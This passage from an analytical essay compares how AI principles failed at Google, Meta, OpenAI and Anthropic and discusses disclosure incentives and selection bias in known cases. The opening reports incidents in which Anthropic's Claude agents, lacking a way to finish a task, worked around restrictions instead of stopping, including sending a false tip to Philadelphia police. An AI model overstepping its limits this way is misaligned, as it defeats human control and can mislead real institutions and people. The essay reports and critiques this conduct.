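The suspension will probably hamper Anthropic's testing considerably, though the company has not estimated by how much. Anthropic sells agents that search the web and fill in forms, and an agent may behave differently on a copy of a website than on the real one. The company also acknowledged that its training was not yet good enough for skills such as searching and using a computer. To stop experimenting on strangers, it has therefore made the skills that most need work harder to test. The suspension does not cover all the activities that led to incidents, since some happened while staff were using Claude for other internal work.

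Anthropic said the incidents had "minimal real-world impact". Most were examples of "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Microsoft's draft code, which ranks human control above finishing a task, would forbid this behaviour, although a written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their own request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names outsiders cannot check most of the claim about minimal impact. The Philadelphia police did speak publicly, and they treated the matter more seriously. In a statement carried by Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they said that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers".

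### Four different failures

The four companies' principles failed in different ways, and a remedy for one would do little for the others.

| Company | What was wrong with the principle or rule | Who brought the problem to light | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Partly vague, then withdrawn | Google, by publishing the new text | It replaced four bans with general promises |
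| Meta | A detailed internal rule contradicted the public policy | Reuters | It deleted the rule and restricted what chatbots discuss with teenagers |
| OpenAI | The threshold was high, and nobody outside could review a decision | The Wall Street Journal | It revised the threshold and promised regular reports |
| Anthropic | The company acted on it late | Anthropic | It suspended live internet access for internal evaluations |

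More precise wording would have helped least at Google, because the company dropped its clearest promise along with its vaguest. A law or contract could have kept the clearest one in force. Meta needed someone independent to read its internal rules, and Anthropic needed to monitor its models as they worked instead of searching the records months later.

OpenAI's case is the hardest to classify while the lawsuits continue. If the company's account is right, its staff correctly applied a clear rule that was too strict, which the company has in effect conceded by changing it. If the plaintiffs are right, the rule may have been adequate and the leadership disregarded it. Changing the rule's threshold would solve the first problem but not the second, because the same leaders could disregard the new rule.

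In all four cases the company made the decision, and the people with most at stake had no part in it. Outside pressure did help produce Google's pledge in 2018, and it made Meta delete its rule and OpenAI change its threshold. Anthropic's suspension is the best evidence here that a company will give up something of value after reporting on itself. But the principle of transparency should not get all the credit, because OpenAI had disclosed incidents of its own in September and critics were already calling for more regulation of AI agents.

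### Why the known cases are mostly failures

These cases cannot show how often AI principles work. A school shooting or a leaked rule about children makes the news, but a manager who turns down a surveillance contract because of the company's principles usually does not. Suppose principles are relevant to 1,000 decisions a year, companies follow them in 900, and journalists uncover four of the 100 breaches. If companies followed them in only 100, journalists with the same time and sources might still uncover just four of the 900 breaches.

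Known cases also make companies that search for incidents and disclose them look worse than companies that don't. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published the incidents it found. A company that never searched would have nothing to report, and an outsider could not tell it apart from a company whose agents behaved perfectly. If customers and regulators punish whoever discloses the most, other companies will search less.

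One case history is enough to show how a principle can fail. Meta's standards show that a chief ethicist's approval does not guarantee a defensible rule. To learn how often principles succeed, researchers would need records of ordinary decisions, including the products a company abandoned and the requests it refused. Companies could keep these records and let an outsider examine a random sample, chosen before anyone knew which decisions had turned out badly.
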